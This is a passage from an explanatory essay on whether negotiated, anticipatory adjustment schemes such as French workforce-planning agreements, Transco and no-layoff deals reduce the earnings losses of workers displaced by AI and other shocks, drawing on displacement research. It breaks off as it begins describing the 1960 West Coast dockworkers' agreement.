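# Do adjustment schemes negotiated in advance reduce the harm of AI job displacement?

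## What job loss costs and what the schemes try to change

Job displacement is the loss of a job because the employer closes, shrinks or changes how work is done. It excludes resignation for a better offer and dismissal for misconduct. Governments, employers and unions run adjustment schemes to soften the loss, with measures such as advance notice, shorter hours in place of layoffs, job-search help, retraining, severance pay and top-ups to lower pay in the next job. An anticipatory scheme begins or is arranged before the worker's last day. In a negotiated scheme, the employer agrees the terms with unions or elected staff representatives, sometimes with the state as a third party. Many schemes are both, but a legal minimum notice period is anticipatory without being negotiated at the firm.

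AI has revived interest in these schemes because it may remove work from many occupations within a short time. Most evidence on the schemes is older and comes from import competition, recessions and plant closures.

Displacement is common even without such a shock. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), a survey of American households, 3.3 million people reported that between January 2023 and December 2025 they had lost a job they had held for at least three years. They lost these jobs because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position or shift. By January 2026 about 66 per cent of them had work again, 18 per cent were unemployed and 16 per cent were outside the labour force. Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49 per cent earned at least as much as before, down from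 about 62 per cent in the survey two years earlier.

### From the decision to the next job

A collective layoff usually unfolds over months. Managers decide to cut jobs, the employer announces the cuts, the workers leave and look for work, and most of them eventually start new jobs. Each scheme acts at some stage of this process, and its timing limits what it can do.

Planning can begin before managers decide on any cuts. French law requires larger firms to negotiate over future jobs and skills, a duty called GPEC from 2005 and GEPP since 2017. This is meant to help people in shrinking occupations retrain or move while they still have a job. When an employer decides it needs less labour, it may agree with the union to reduce staff through retirements and resignations. It may also cut hours instead of jobs and use short-time work, a subsidy such as Germany's Kurzarbeit that replaces part of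 the pay workers lose.

Once layoffs are certain, advance notice gives workers time to look for another job before their pay stops. The employer may also sign a social plan, an agreement on what it will provide in a collective layoff, such as severance pay, job-search help or courses. Public programmes often start only after the worker's last day. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the American programme that gave training and longer income support to workers who lost jobs to trade, worked this way until it lapsed in 2022. Wage insurance starts when the worker takes a new job at lower pay, and temporarily covers part of the difference.

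### How researchers measure the loss

An earnings loss is how much less a displaced worker earns over a period than they would have earned without losing their job. Researchers can't observe what the worker would have earned, so they estimate it from the earnings of similar workers who kept their jobs.

In *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) used employers' tax records to track the earnings of long-serving workers in Pennsylvania. Those who left shrinking firms in the last quarter of 1981 had earned an average of $21,868 a year in 1974–79 and earned $19,759 in 1986, a drop of about $2,100 in 1987 dollars. Over the same period, the annual earnings of workers who stayed with one employer rose by $3,095. If the displaced workers' earnings would otherwise have grown by the same amount, losing their jobs cost them $5,203 in 1986,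 more than twice that drop.

The measured loss also depends on the starting year. On average, the Pennsylvania workers' pay began to fall about three years before they left, and by their final quarter it was about $1,000 below its expected level. Temporary layoffs explain about half of that early decline. Using the last year in the old job as the baseline would therefore understate the loss, and a scheme that starts when layoffs are announced comes after some of the loss has happened.

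Jacobson and colleagues also extended this comparison into what economists now call an event study, which estimates a separate effect for each period before and after the layoff, in their case each quarter. The yearly version that Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, applied to seven European countries is:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σₖ γₖ · 1(t = dᵢ + k) + Σₖ θₖ · 1(t = dᵢ + k) · Displacedᵢ + Xᵢₜβ + rᵢₜ

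yᵢₜ is the outcome for worker i in year t, which is earnings, employment or the logarithm of the daily wage. αᵢ captures the worker's permanent characteristics, and λₜ captures effects common to all workers in year t. dᵢ is the layoff year, and k is the number of years from the layoff, running from five before to five after. The indicator 1(t = dᵢ + k) equals one when year t is k years from the layoff and zero otherwise. Displacedᵢ is one for a worker who lost the job and zero for a matched worker who did not. Each pair shares a layoff year, so γₖ captures the path common to both workers and θₖ captures the additional change among the displaced. Xᵢₜ is age squared, and rᵢₜ is the residual.

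The researchers set θ to zero three years before the layoff, so θ₅ is the shortfall five years after it, beyond any gap that already existed. Interpreting θ₅ as the effect of job loss requires assuming parallel trends, meaning that both groups' earnings would have followed the same trend without the layoff. Data from before the layoff can make this assumption plausible but cannot prove it.

Bertheau and colleagues studied displaced workers aged 50 or under, with at least three years in the job, at sites with 50 or more employees where employment fell by at least 30 per cent in the year. A cut that deep makes it unlikely that a worker left by choice or was dismissed for poor performance. They matched each displaced worker to a comparison worker of the same sex, in the same industry and year, with similar past earnings, age, length of service and employer size.

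Estimates of the loss depend heavily on which workers the displaced are compared with. Jacobson and colleagues' Pennsylvania study compared them with people who kept the same job for the entire period, an unusually fortunate group. Bertheau and colleagues let their comparison workers quit or lose work for other reasons, and found that requiring unbroken employment could double the estimated loss. But the Pennsylvania study also left out about a quarter of separated workers because they never reappeared in the state's earnings records, and including them would have added around 15 percentage points to the loss. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare. They also describe long-serving employees of larger firms, and workers with the seniority of the Pennsylvania sample made up only about 18 per cent of Americans displaced in the early 1980s.

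### How large the losses are, and how long they last

The displaced workers in Pennsylvania earned about 40 per cent less than expected in the first year after separation and about 25 per cent less in the fifth, with little recovery after the third. Losses varied widely by industry. Five years after separation, workers from primary metals earned 40 per cent less than expected, compared with 3.5 per cent less for those from finance, insurance and real estate.

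Job loss can reduce earnings for years even in Germany, which has stronger job protection and a larger welfare state. In *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2022) studied West German men who lost stable full-time jobs in mass layoffs. The men's earnings fell by slightly less than 30 per cent in the year of displacement and were still about 15 per cent lower ten years later. The gap remained visible after fifteen years, and losses were larger for men who lost their jobs in recessions.

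Bertheau and colleagues used the same method for every country, so their figures are the best available for comparison. Each number below is the change relative to matched workers.

| Country | Earnings after 1 year | Earnings after 5 years | Employment rate after 5 years (points) | Daily wage of those in work after 5 years (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 | −4% |
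| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 | −8% |
| France | −20% | −12% | −6 | −7% |
| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 | −12% |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 | −5% |
| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 | −7% |
| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 | −17% |

The north–south divide in earnings losses comes mostly from differences in how many displaced workers find work again. Portuguese workers who find a new job lose about 5 per cent in daily pay, hardly more than Danes do, but average earnings losses in Portugal are twice as large as in Denmark. Between 15 and 25 per cent of displaced workers in Spain, Italy and Portugal had not returned to work within five years. The seven countries differ in too many other ways for the table to show whether adjustment schemes produced the Nordic or French results. Judging a particular scheme requires separate evidence of its effect.

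These are losses of earnings, not income, because unemployment benefit makes up for some of the lost pay. Schmieder and colleagues calculated that in Germany it replaced only about 25 per cent of what displaced workers lost. The benefit stops when the person finds a job, and much of the loss comes afterwards.

### The parts of the loss

A displaced worker can lose money by spending time out of work, working fewer hours in a new job, moving to an employer that pays everyone less, or having skills that are worth less outside the old firm or occupation. Researchers broadly agree that time out of work accounts for most of the loss at first and lower pay for most of it later, but they disagree about why the pay is lower.

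Jacobson and colleagues estimated that unemployment could account for at most about a quarter of the cumulative loss. In Germany, the displaced men worked about 95 fewer days than their matched counterparts in the first year after the layoff, and about 30 fewer a year in the long run. Their daily wages fell by 8 to 9 per cent at first, and the gap narrowed only to about 6 per cent. By these figures, lost days and lower wages matter about equally in the long run. But some of the workers recorded as earning nothing had become self-employed, joined the civil service or emigrated. Among people who appear in the records as working or drawing benefits, lower wages explain about two thirds of the long-term loss.

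Hours worked are harder to study because few governments record them, but Washington State does. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) used the state's records on people who lost long-held jobs in 2008–2010. Five years later, those workers earned 16 per cent less than the comparison group. In the first year, almost all of the loss came from lost hours, including weeks without any work. By the fifth year, lost hours explained about 30 per cent of the loss and lower hourly pay about 70 per cent.

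To find out how much of the lower pay comes from the employer, economists look at people who change jobs. If the same people regularly earn more at one firm than at another, the difference is that firm's pay premium, and a worker who moves from a high-premium to a low-premium firm loses it. The estimates of its importance are far apart:

- In Germany, lost premiums explain most of the wage loss.
- In the seven-country study they explain 35 per cent of it in Spain, 44 to 57 per cent in Denmark, Italy, Sweden and Austria, 68 per cent in France and practically all of it in Portugal.
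- In Washington State they explain only 17 per cent, and some 70 per cent of the displaced workers moved to employers with the same or a higher premium.
- In Ohio, Moore and Scott-Clayton (2025), in *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses*, put long-run losses at 22 per cent of earnings and traced one quarter of that to the premium, or half for people laid off from manufacturing.

The findings probably differ partly because the studies covered different kinds of displaced workers. Schmieder and colleagues found that German workers from the lowest-paying fifth of employers that cut jobs lost no pay premium and had no lasting wage cut, while those from the top fifth lost more than 10 per cent. A sample with many well-paying factories will show a large employer effect, which fits the Ohio result for manufacturing. Differences in method presumably explain some of the remaining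 disagreement.

Lachowska and colleagues attributed about 57 per cent of the hourly wage loss in Washington to losing the match, meaning whatever made a worker worth more to that employer than to others, such as a particularly good fit of skills. They attributed another 26 per cent to a direct effect of displacement, which could include lost seniority or the stigma of a layoff. Skills can also be specific to an occupation rather than a firm. Five years after losing their jobs, Pennsylvania factory workers who found other manufacturing jobs were earning 17 to 19 per cent less than expected, compared with 38 per cent less for those who left manufacturing.

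Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, give occupational skill a much larger role. They used online job advertisements to measure how fast employers' demand for computer and software skills grew in each occupation between 2007 and 2017, and compared this with displaced workers' earnings. Workers from the fastest-changing occupations lost the most, and this result comes from those who switched out of those occupations. They conclude that technological change accounts for 45 per cent of the earnings decline after job loss, because workers without the new skills move to occupations where their old skills still count but pay less. This 45 per cent cannot be added to the employer's share, because one move can change both employer and occupation. In the German data, changes of industry and occupation also mattered, but they explained less of the wage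 loss than premiums did and overlapped with them.

How long a person is out of work seems to affect later pay too. German workers who went straight into a new job took a pay cut of about 5 per cent, which mostly disappeared over time. For those out of work for one to three months, the cut was about 10 per cent at first and 6 per cent after five years, and longer gaps went with larger cuts. This is only a correlation, since people with poor prospects may take longer to find work. *Job Displacement and Job Mobility*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports a similar pattern among American workers and little evidence that differences between workers, fading skills or local conditions explain it. If a long gap itself lowers pay, an anticipatory scheme that shortens the gap also raises later pay.

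Evidence from occupations that declined slowly indirectly supports acting early. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed Swedish workers whose occupations shrank over years or decades. It found that the decline cost them no more than 2 to 5 per cent of their earnings over 1986–2013, though the lowest-paid lost up to 8 to 11 per cent. Edin and colleagues think retirements, fewer new entrants and moves to other occupations probably absorbed much of the decline. An anticipatory scheme tries to create some of the time for adjustment that a slow decline allows.

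### A worker on $50,000

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year, loses the job, is out of work for six months and then earns $40,000 a year for five years. The six months cost $25,000. The lower pay costs $10,000 a year, or $50,000 over the five years. The total is $75,000, about 27 per cent of the $275,000 that the old job would have paid over the same five and a half years.

This example is simplified and on the severe side. The 20 per cent pay cut is larger than the average wage loss in any of the seven European countries, though smaller than the Pennsylvania earnings loss. The example leaves out pay growth, benefits and severance, and it stops counting losses early. If the $10,000 gap lasted another five years, the total would be $125,000, and the period without work would account for only a fifth of it.

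If the $10,000 annual gap splits in the Washington proportions, about $3,000 comes from fewer hours and $7,000 from lower wages: $1,200 from a lower-paying employer, $4,000 from the lost match and $1,800 from the direct effect. With the French share for employer premiums, the lower-paying employer would account for nearly $4,800 of the $7,000. Helping workers reach better-paying employers should therefore do a lot of good where premiums matter most. If the match matters most, it is hard to see what a scheme could do about the loss except keep the worker in the firm.

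| Point in the layoff | Mechanism | Part of the $75,000 it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Before any decision | Negotiated workforce planning | Potentially all of it, if the worker moves to a comparable job in time |
| Decision | Agreements to shrink without layoffs; short-time work | Most of it, if the job survives |
| Announcement to last day | Advance notice; early job-search help | The $25,000, and perhaps some of the $50,000 through a better job |
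| Around or after the last day | Retraining under a closure agreement or TAA | The $50,000, at the risk of a longer spell without pay |
| New job | Wage insurance | No direct effect on earnings, but it replaces some of the $50,000 |

Saving a job does not always prevent the whole loss. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that workers who kept their jobs in distressed firms lost about 20 per cent as much as those who were let go, which would be $15,000 in this example. If the worker instead lost the job and took a lower-paid one, wage insurance covering half the pay gap for two years would provide $10,000. It would raise the worker's earnings only if the prospect of the payment led to a quicker return to work. Each month less of searching would add about $3,300, a month's pay in the new job.

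### Judging whether a scheme worked

An event study measures what job loss costs. Measuring whether a scheme reduced that cost is a separate problem, because the people and firms that use a scheme differ from those that do not. A motivated worker, for example, may both sign up for a course and find a job sooner. One remedy is a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below an eligibility cut-off, who are otherwise alike. If a duty began at 300 employees, researchers could compare workers at firms with 295 and 305. The method is convincing near the cut-off but gives little guidance about firms with 5,000.

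A scheme can also cause lock-in, the earnings a worker loses by searching or working less during a programme. If a course keeps the $50,000 worker out of work for three extra months, the worker loses $10,000 in pay at the new job's rate. To make up that loss over the remaining four and three-quarter years, the course must raise annual pay by about $2,100, or 5 per cent. A study that ends after one year will include the lock-in loss but miss most of the gain.

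Governments face a similar risk, called windfall, of spending money on something the employer or worker would have done anyway, such as subsidizing training that the firm had already budgeted for. A scheme can also work well for its users but do little overall because of low take-up, the share of eligible people who use it. If help is worth $10,000 to each user but reaches only one eligible worker in ten, it is worth an average of $1,000 per eligible worker.

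## Workforce planning that firms must negotiate: the French case

The French duty to negotiate with unions over future jobs and skills comes first in the sequence because it applies whether or not managers plan cuts. It was originally called GPEC, for *gestion prévisionnelle des emplois et des compétences* (forward planning of jobs and skills), and was later renamed GEPP, for *gestion des emplois et des parcours professionnels* (management of jobs and careers).

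Workforce planning in France predates the duty to negotiate it. In 1969 a national agreement between employers and unions urged firms to forecast their employment needs, and from 1989 firms had to consult their works councils, the elected staff bodies, about such forecasts. Planning did not prevent layoffs in the recession of the early 1990s. By 2005 the government thought French firms still dealt with job cuts only once a crisis had arrived. DGEFP's *Bilan du volet mutations économiques de la loi du 18 janvier 2005* (2007), a review by the labour ministry's employment department, gives another reason for the duty. Only firms with more than 1,000 employees had to offer laid-off workers real help in finding new jobs, so more than 80 per cent of laid-off workers were not guaranteed any.

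### What the law requires

The law of 18 January 2005, known as the Borloo law after the minister behind it, covers firms and groups with at least 300 employees in France, and Europe-wide groups with at least 150 there. In *Anticiper et concerter les mutations*, a 2007 report to the government, Rouilleault counted 4,535 firms with 300 or more employees, which employed 38.8 per cent of workers outside farming and public administration. Including smaller firms that belong to large groups brought the total to about 47,000 firms and 48.6 per cent of workers, leaving about half of workers with employers the law does not cover.

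The 2005 law required employers to open talks on two subjects. The first was how to inform and consult the works council about the firm's strategy and its likely effects on jobs and pay. The second was a system for planning jobs and skills, with supporting measures such as training, skills reviews and help for people who change occupation or move house.

Government ordinances in 2017 shifted the emphasis from forecasting to individual careers. DREETS Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur's *Etat des lieux du dialogue social sur la GEPP en Paca* (2024), a study by the state labour office for the region around Marseille, sets out the current rules. Employers and unions must negotiate every three years unless they agree on another interval of up to four years. The compulsory topics include the planning system, training, moves between jobs and sites, the firm's use of different kinds of contract and the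 information it gives subcontractors. Discussing which occupations economic or technological change threatens is optional, so an employer can meet its duty without identifying any job that new technology puts at risk.

Employers must negotiate but need not reach an agreement. One firm in the Marseille region ended its talks in both 2020 and 2021 with a signed record of disagreement. A union can sue an employer that never opens talks, but the case can take years. In November 2018 a branch of the CFDT union asked a court to make a retail chain with 1,926 employees start negotiating, with a fine that would grow until it did. The Cour de cassation (2024), France's highest court for employment disputes, ruled on the case almost six years later. It is less clear whether direct fines apply to workforce planning. The regional labour office describes a financial penalty for employers that fail to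 negotiate, but an older union guide, Force ouvrière's *Négociations obligatoires dans l'entreprise*, does not include workforce planning in its list of topics with such penalties.

### One firm's plan

A perfume maker with about 1,000 employees signed a three-year agreement in July 2023, which the regional study quotes at length. It provides for an internal "observatory" of managers and human resources staff to map the firm's occupations and keep the map current. Such maps were the most common tool in the agreements the labour office read. They group occupations into families and mark each one as fragile, changing, stable or growing.

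People in fragile occupations then get priority for help, which varies by employer. Some employers add up to €300 to a worker's state training account when a course costs more than the balance. Others let workers try out a colleague's job to see what it involves.

The perfume maker's most substantial offer lets an employee work for up to two years at another company in the group, or at a member of a network of large employers in the south of France. Afterwards the employee can return to a post at the same grade and pay, or join the host company permanently if it has an opening. Employees can therefore test a new career without giving up the old job, and avoid the months without pay that account for most of a displaced worker's early loss, which a €300 top-up would barely offset.

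Departures come last. A perfume-industry agreement from the same month, apparently the same agreement, refers to two ways of adjusting if the firm is overstaffed, which are asking for volunteers to leave and changing employment terms by collective agreement. French law offers a range of such instruments, and a GEPP agreement can lead to several.

| Instrument | What happens to the worker |
|---|---|
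| Secure voluntary mobility | Works for another employer, with the right to come back; the original employer must consent |
| Mobility leave | Prepares a new career through training and trial jobs; the contract ends afterwards |
| Collective voluntary-departure agreement (*rupture conventionnelle collective*) | Volunteers leave, without layoffs, to meet an agreed target for job cuts |
| Collective performance agreement | New terms, for example on the place of work, override the contract; the employer may dismiss anyone who refuses |
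| Formal layoff plan (*plan de sauvegarde de l'emploi*) | The employer dismisses workers and must offer help with finding other work |

Workforce planning and job cuts overlapped from the start. Of the 65 agreements that DGEFP reviewed for 2005 and 2006, 43 per cent organised voluntary departures, and seven were also agreements on how to conduct a layoff. About a fifth let older workers stop work early, typically on 65 to 80 per cent of gross pay. Only nine emphasised identifying threatened occupations. Agreements that dealt with mobility used the usual measures from layoff plans, such as removal costs and an in-house job centre. Nine provided a supplement for workers whose new job paid less, sometimes including jobs outside the group, a small private form of wage insurance.

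### How many firms signed, and what they signed

Firms signed few agreements at first. The ministry counted 7 in 2005 and 58 in 2006, when employers notified nearly 1,300 layoff plans a year. *Accords d'entreprises sur la GPEC* (Baron, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2012), a set of case studies for the labour ministry, put the total at 279 three years after the law and 579 at the end of 2008. It also reported that fewer than 2 per cent of firms under the duty had signed an agreement, and that agreements covered 16 per cent of employees in all such firms.

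The second figure understates compliance. Most of the 47,000 firms are small members of large groups, and one group agreement fulfils the duty for all of them. Dividing the 579 agreements by the 4,535 firms with 300 or more employees gives about 13 per cent, a fairer but still rough measure. That is low for a legal obligation, but in 2007 the ministry could not say how many firms had opened talks without signing anything, so nobody knows how many broke the law. Filings have grown modestly since then, at least around Marseille, where firms filed 87 texts in 2008–10 and 107 in 2020–22.

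The regional labour office reviewed a random sample of 30 agreements from 2020 to 2023, 22 of them from firms above the threshold, and found that most largely restated what the law already required. It called these "parrot" agreements, a term borrowed from a law professor. Only half the texts described a training plan. The office had no information on what firms did after signing.

Baron and colleagues did look at what happened afterwards, interviewing 196 people in 12 firms. They had to approach more than 90 firms to find those 12, and some that refused said their agreement had produced no results. The cases therefore over-represent firms that were pleased with their plans, and even in these firms the forecasts were often sketchy. Most training, hiring and promotion went on as before, and in three of the 12 the agreement had little effect on how the firm managed people.

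Oiry, Bellini and colleagues (2013), in *La GPEC*, draw on the ministry's other set of 12 case studies, with 120 interviews. They sort the agreements into four types, by whether the employer mainly wanted to cut costs or develop skills and whether it looked for solutions inside or outside the firm. They also identify the firm that best fits each type. The firms described below are real, but their names are invented.

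| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentalised | Reduce staff, largely through moves within the group | Andrauto, a carmaker that had shed 20,000 jobs since 2007 |
| Externalised | Reduce staff by helping people find work elsewhere | Micro, a chipmaker that set up a local association to help employees plan a career outside the firm |
| Agent of change | Raise skills within the firm | Bankpro, a bank with 1,143 employees, where yearly skills reviews guide training and pay |
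| Pooled and territorial | Raise skills together with other local employers | Egal, a cookware maker that shares a staff-lending scheme with nearby metal firms |

Firms can move between types. A diesel-engine company, for example, signed a cost-cutting agreement in 2006 and one centred on skills in 2010, after business had improved. The bank Septentrion negotiated because the law required it to, and put almost nothing into practice. Oiry and colleagues found no serious forecasting in any of the four types. They note from earlier research that firms struggled to predict their own strategy even three years ahead, let alone the jobs and skills it would need.

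### Paperwork, or preparation for layoffs?

Critics complain that empty agreements waste everyone's time and that effective ones may lead to job cuts. In the preface to Rouilleault's report, the head of the ministry's employment department wrote that unions feared workforce planning (GPEC) would be a first step towards collective layoffs, or at best hoped it would prevent them. He thought employers worried about legal risk and might do the minimum. Some union representatives whom Oiry and colleagues interviewed combined GPEC with PSE, the abbreviation for a layoff plan, into "GPSE".

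Baron and colleagues raise a related worry, that firms were shifting responsibility for job security onto workers. Firms had largely given up forecasting jobs and instead equipped individuals to manage their own careers, through interviews, training rights and help with moving. This is realistic when nobody can forecast well, but a firm that has offered everyone a skills review may feel that it has done its part.

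The same researchers nevertheless argue for keeping the duty. They say it costs firms little, and that large companies tend to comply with the law out of habit, which strengthens managers and unions who want to plan seriously. Their best example is a factory they call Motrice, which made transport equipment and had signed an agreement in January 2008 because it expected to grow. When the financial crisis left it with too many workers, managers said the agreement had given them a method for informing staff and avoiding layoffs. Early retirement for workers with past exposure to asbestos took care of a fifth of the surplus, so the result was not due to planning alone.

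Others point to the information that workers gain. At Andrauto, unions and managers could hardly discuss declining occupations before the observatory existed. The group then set up an international joint committee on its strategy. At Micro, unions that had refused the first agreement signed the second because they wanted a say in the association that now influenced many careers.

Preparing for job cuts may also help workers, because someone who leaves voluntarily for a job already lined up may lose far less than someone laid off a year later. Whether that holds depends on where the leavers end up, which few firms have tracked. Timing matters too. The workers in the 2012 studies who had volunteered to retrain for careers outside their firms could not complete the moves they wanted because the crisis had arrived.

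### Transitions Collectives: paying firms to act early

One explanation for thin agreements is that employers lack the money to retrain people for jobs elsewhere. Transitions Collectives, or Transco, tested what would happen if the state paid. The labour ministry, employers and unions negotiated the scheme in response to the Covid crisis, and it began in January 2021. They hoped to move people from threatened jobs into occupations short of workers in the same area, without a period of unemployment.

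Centre Inffo's *Le dispositif Transitions collectives (Transco)* (2025), a practical guide to training law, describes the procedure:

1. The employer lists its fragile jobs in a GEPP agreement. A firm with fewer than 300 employees can decide on the list itself after consulting its staff council.
2. A careers adviser and the regional Transitions Pro body, which handles funding, explain the scheme to the people in those jobs.
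3. Workers who want to take part give their written consent and prepare a plan with the adviser. The employer undertakes to pay whatever public money does not cover.
4. They train for up to 24 months or 2,400 hours for an occupation in demand locally.

Workers kept their contract and pay throughout. The state paid all or part of the cost of wages and courses, depending on the size of the firm. A second strand, for firms closer to cutting jobs, used mobility leave under a GEPP or collective voluntary-departure agreement. Workers on that strand lost their contract when the programme ended, according to DREETS Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes (2022), another regional labour office.

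Very few people took part in Transco. Transitions Pro Nouvelle-Aquitaine's *Transitions collectives* (2024) covers four years of the scheme in the region around Bordeaux. Officials contacted all 2,000 firms they had identified as being in difficulty, and 46 employers joined. Roughly 1,000 of their employees heard about the scheme at meetings, about 200 saw an adviser and about 100 applied for funding. Transitions Pro Nouvelle-Aquitaine helps nearly 5,000 people a year with other career moves. It ran Transco in the region and wanted the government to renew the scheme, so it had no motive to understate the numbers.

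Most of the drop came at the first step, where only about one firm in 43 signed up. Transitions Pro Nouvelle-Aquitaine gives three reasons. Employers thought joining would mark them as failing. Many could not see far enough ahead, and some that had not joined went on to lay off the workers whose jobs had been fragile. Others feared too many people would leave at once and disrupt production.

Workers were more willing than their employers, but most still declined. At a property group in the Dordogne, where the housing slump had affected 80 jobs, a quarter of the staff concerned took advice and five changed career. At an energy company winding down extraction, two of the 16 people in at-risk jobs chose to retrain. Staying put can be sensible for someone who doubts that the job will disappear or would have to start again at the bottom of another trade.

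The people Transco did reach were often those who fare badly after a layoff. Over 40 per cent were manual workers, and more than a third were over 45 and had left school without the *baccalauréat*. One participant, the only employee of a sports association hit hard by the pandemic, spent nearly 18 months training in electrical work and plumbing. Cases like this suggest that the design suited some workers well, though nobody knows what they would have earned without the scheme.

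*Transitions professionnelles* (Bourguignon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024), a report by the national social affairs inspectorate, also described Transco as attractive in theory but little used in practice. The inspectors recommended abolishing it and paying for retraining in struggling firms from an existing national fund, through regional offices that would bring employers together. They also recommended closing Pro-A, a work-study scheme for changing jobs within a firm, because its conditions were too strict. *Formation professionnelle*, the training annex to the 2026 budget, lists a "période de reconversion professionnelle", or retraining period, alongside both schemes.

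### Planning for automation and AI

AI barely features in the agreements from the Marseille region. The labour office's study mentions it once, in a remark about digital processes in public administration. The agreements date from 2020 to 2023, and most came before firms had much experience with generative AI. The law allows agreements to cover AI, since employers and unions may list the occupations that technology threatens. But AI changes quickly relative to a negotiating cycle of three or four years, so a plan will soon be out of date unless an observatory revises its map between negotiations.

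Two of the 2012 cases suggest what planning for automation might look like. A motorway operator tried to automate some occupations only as fast as its staff could adapt, and concentrated on moving people to other jobs. However, it faced little competition, and Baron and colleagues class its agreement among those with little effect, partly because few jobs were in danger. Bankpro was automating customer services and streamlining its back office. It could afford an elaborate skills policy because banking is a high-margin business, but it adopted the policy only after a series of layoff plans, the last of which had halved its workforce.

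Both firms were able to adjust gradually. A company whose competitors are using AI to cut prices may not be able to slow down to protect its staff, and would then need outside help, such as Transco money or a shared scheme like Egal's.

### Did planning reduce workers' losses?

No published study appears to have measured the effect of GPEC, GEPP or Transco on layoffs or earnings against a credible comparison group. Baron and colleagues concluded in 2012 that the available figures could not show whether planning achieved its aims. In 2024, Bourguignon and colleagues were unable to document what firms were doing about career changes because of gaps in the data on training plans and company agreements.

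The 300-employee threshold looks like a natural place for a regression discontinuity, but low take-up gets in the way. The effect of having an agreement would be:

effect = (Y₊ − Y₋) / (A₊ − A₋)

Y₊ and Y₋ are the average later earnings of workers in firms just above and just below the threshold, and A₊ and A₋ are the shares of those workers with an agreement. Suppose an agreement raised later earnings by 2 per cent, and crossing the threshold raised the share of workers with one by 15 percentage points. Average earnings would then differ by only 0.3 per cent across the threshold, a difference very hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between firms. Researchers would also have to leave out small firms in large groups, because the duty already covers them. Other rules, including compulsory staff committees, also begin at 300 employees, so any gap in earnings might come from those.

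A more promising approach would follow individual workers. Employers must file their agreements in a national database, D@ccord, and the texts sometimes list the fragile occupations. If researchers could link the agreements to payroll records, they could track everyone who held a fragile job when their firm signed and compare them with people in the same occupation at similar firms that signed later. They would need several years of earnings data from before the agreement, since some firms sign because they already expect trouble.

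A study of these agreements would need to include the people who left voluntarily. An agreement that persuades 100 workers to resign can prevent up to 100 layoffs, so it would look successful in a study that counted only layoffs, even if all 100 workers ended up in worse jobs.

France may already offer a good way to measure the effect of retraining, by comparing similar workers who did and did not get funding. Workers can apply on their own initiative for a *projet de transition professionnelle*, paid leave to train for another occupation. Regional committees fund about 70 per cent of applications and apply different standards, so similar people get different decisions depending on where they live. Bourguignon and colleagues report that barely 60 per cent of participants had changed career six months after their course, but without a figure for rejected applicants, this is weak evidence of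 the leave's effect. They also proposed a minimum points score for approval. If the government adopted one, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly passed with those who narrowly failed.

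## Agreements to shrink or automate without layoffs

A French employer can meet its planning duty and still lay people off a year later. Some employers go further and promise not to dismiss anyone for several years if the union accepts new machinery, lower pay or a smaller workforce. The two sides usually reach such agreements when managers know they need fewer people but have not yet decided who must go.

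### Why both sides might sign

Employers can offer help without negotiating, but negotiation can improve on this, partly by giving workers more information. Managers know the company's orders and investment plans and workers don't, so workers have reason to doubt a manager who says jobs must go. Representatives who have seen the figures may accept a pay freeze or a new machine that they would otherwise fight. Workers can also contribute money, usually by giving up pay rises, though in the Austrian steel industry they paid a levy on wages towards retraining. A signed agreement with an arbitrator to settle disputes is also harder for an employer to abandon than a verbal assurance.

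Suppose a machine saves a firm $120,000 for each job it removes, and each displaced worker loses $75,000, as in the earlier example. Any payment to the worker between those amounts would leave both sides better off than if the machine had never arrived. The firm would still prefer to install the machine and pay nothing, so it will pay only if the workers can delay installation or if the firm needs their cooperation. If the machine saves only $50,000 a job, the firm may still want it, but the saving is too small to cover the worker's loss.

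Even a good agreement is fragile because workers give up their old rules at once, while the employer's promise runs for years. By the time the agreement expires, the machines are in place and the union has less bargaining power. Employers fear the opposite problem, which economists call hold-up. Once a firm has paid for equipment it cannot easily move, the union may demand a larger share of the proceeds, and a firm that expects this may not invest.

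A job-security promise can also become too expensive to keep, and Volkswagen's 2004 agreement provided for that. According to the EU research agency Eurofound, the agreement could be cancelled with three months' notice if consultation and mediation failed to produce a new one.

### Shrinking through departures

The usual way to cut jobs without layoffs is to stop replacing people who leave. If a share q of the workforce leaves each year and the firm hires nobody, the time it takes to cut the workforce by a share c is:

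t = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − q)

With 5 per cent leaving each year, a 30 per cent cut takes ln 0.7 / ln 0.95, or about seven years.

| Share leaving each year | Years to cut 15% | Years to cut 30% | Years to cut 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.3 | 11.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 7.0 | 13.5 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 3.4 | 6.6 |

Waiting for people to leave costs a firm little if the work disappears as fast as they do, but a great deal if the work disappears at once. If 5 per cent of staff left each year, a firm with 1,000 employees that suddenly needed only 700 would pay for about 980 years of work it did not need before it got there. At $50,000 a year that is $49 million, or roughly $164,000 for each job removed. This is more than twice what the worker in the earlier example loses from a layoff, so the firm would do better to offer people generous payments to leave.

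In practice, firms combine early retirement and severance offers, which raise the departure rate, with internal moves, which are needed because the people who leave are rarely in the departments with too many staff. If a warehouse is automating and the accounts office has vacancies, some warehouse workers have to retrain for accounts work. The departure rate can also fall just when the firm needs it to rise, because people keep secure jobs when other employers are not hiring.

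### The dockworkers' agreement of 1960

In the 1950s, contracts and custom at US West Coast ports limited the size of the loads dockworkers moved, fixed the number of men in a gang and sometimes made them handle the same cargo more than once. These rules preserved work, but shipping companies wanted to end them. In October 1960, the employers' association and the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, agreed on a price for ending them.

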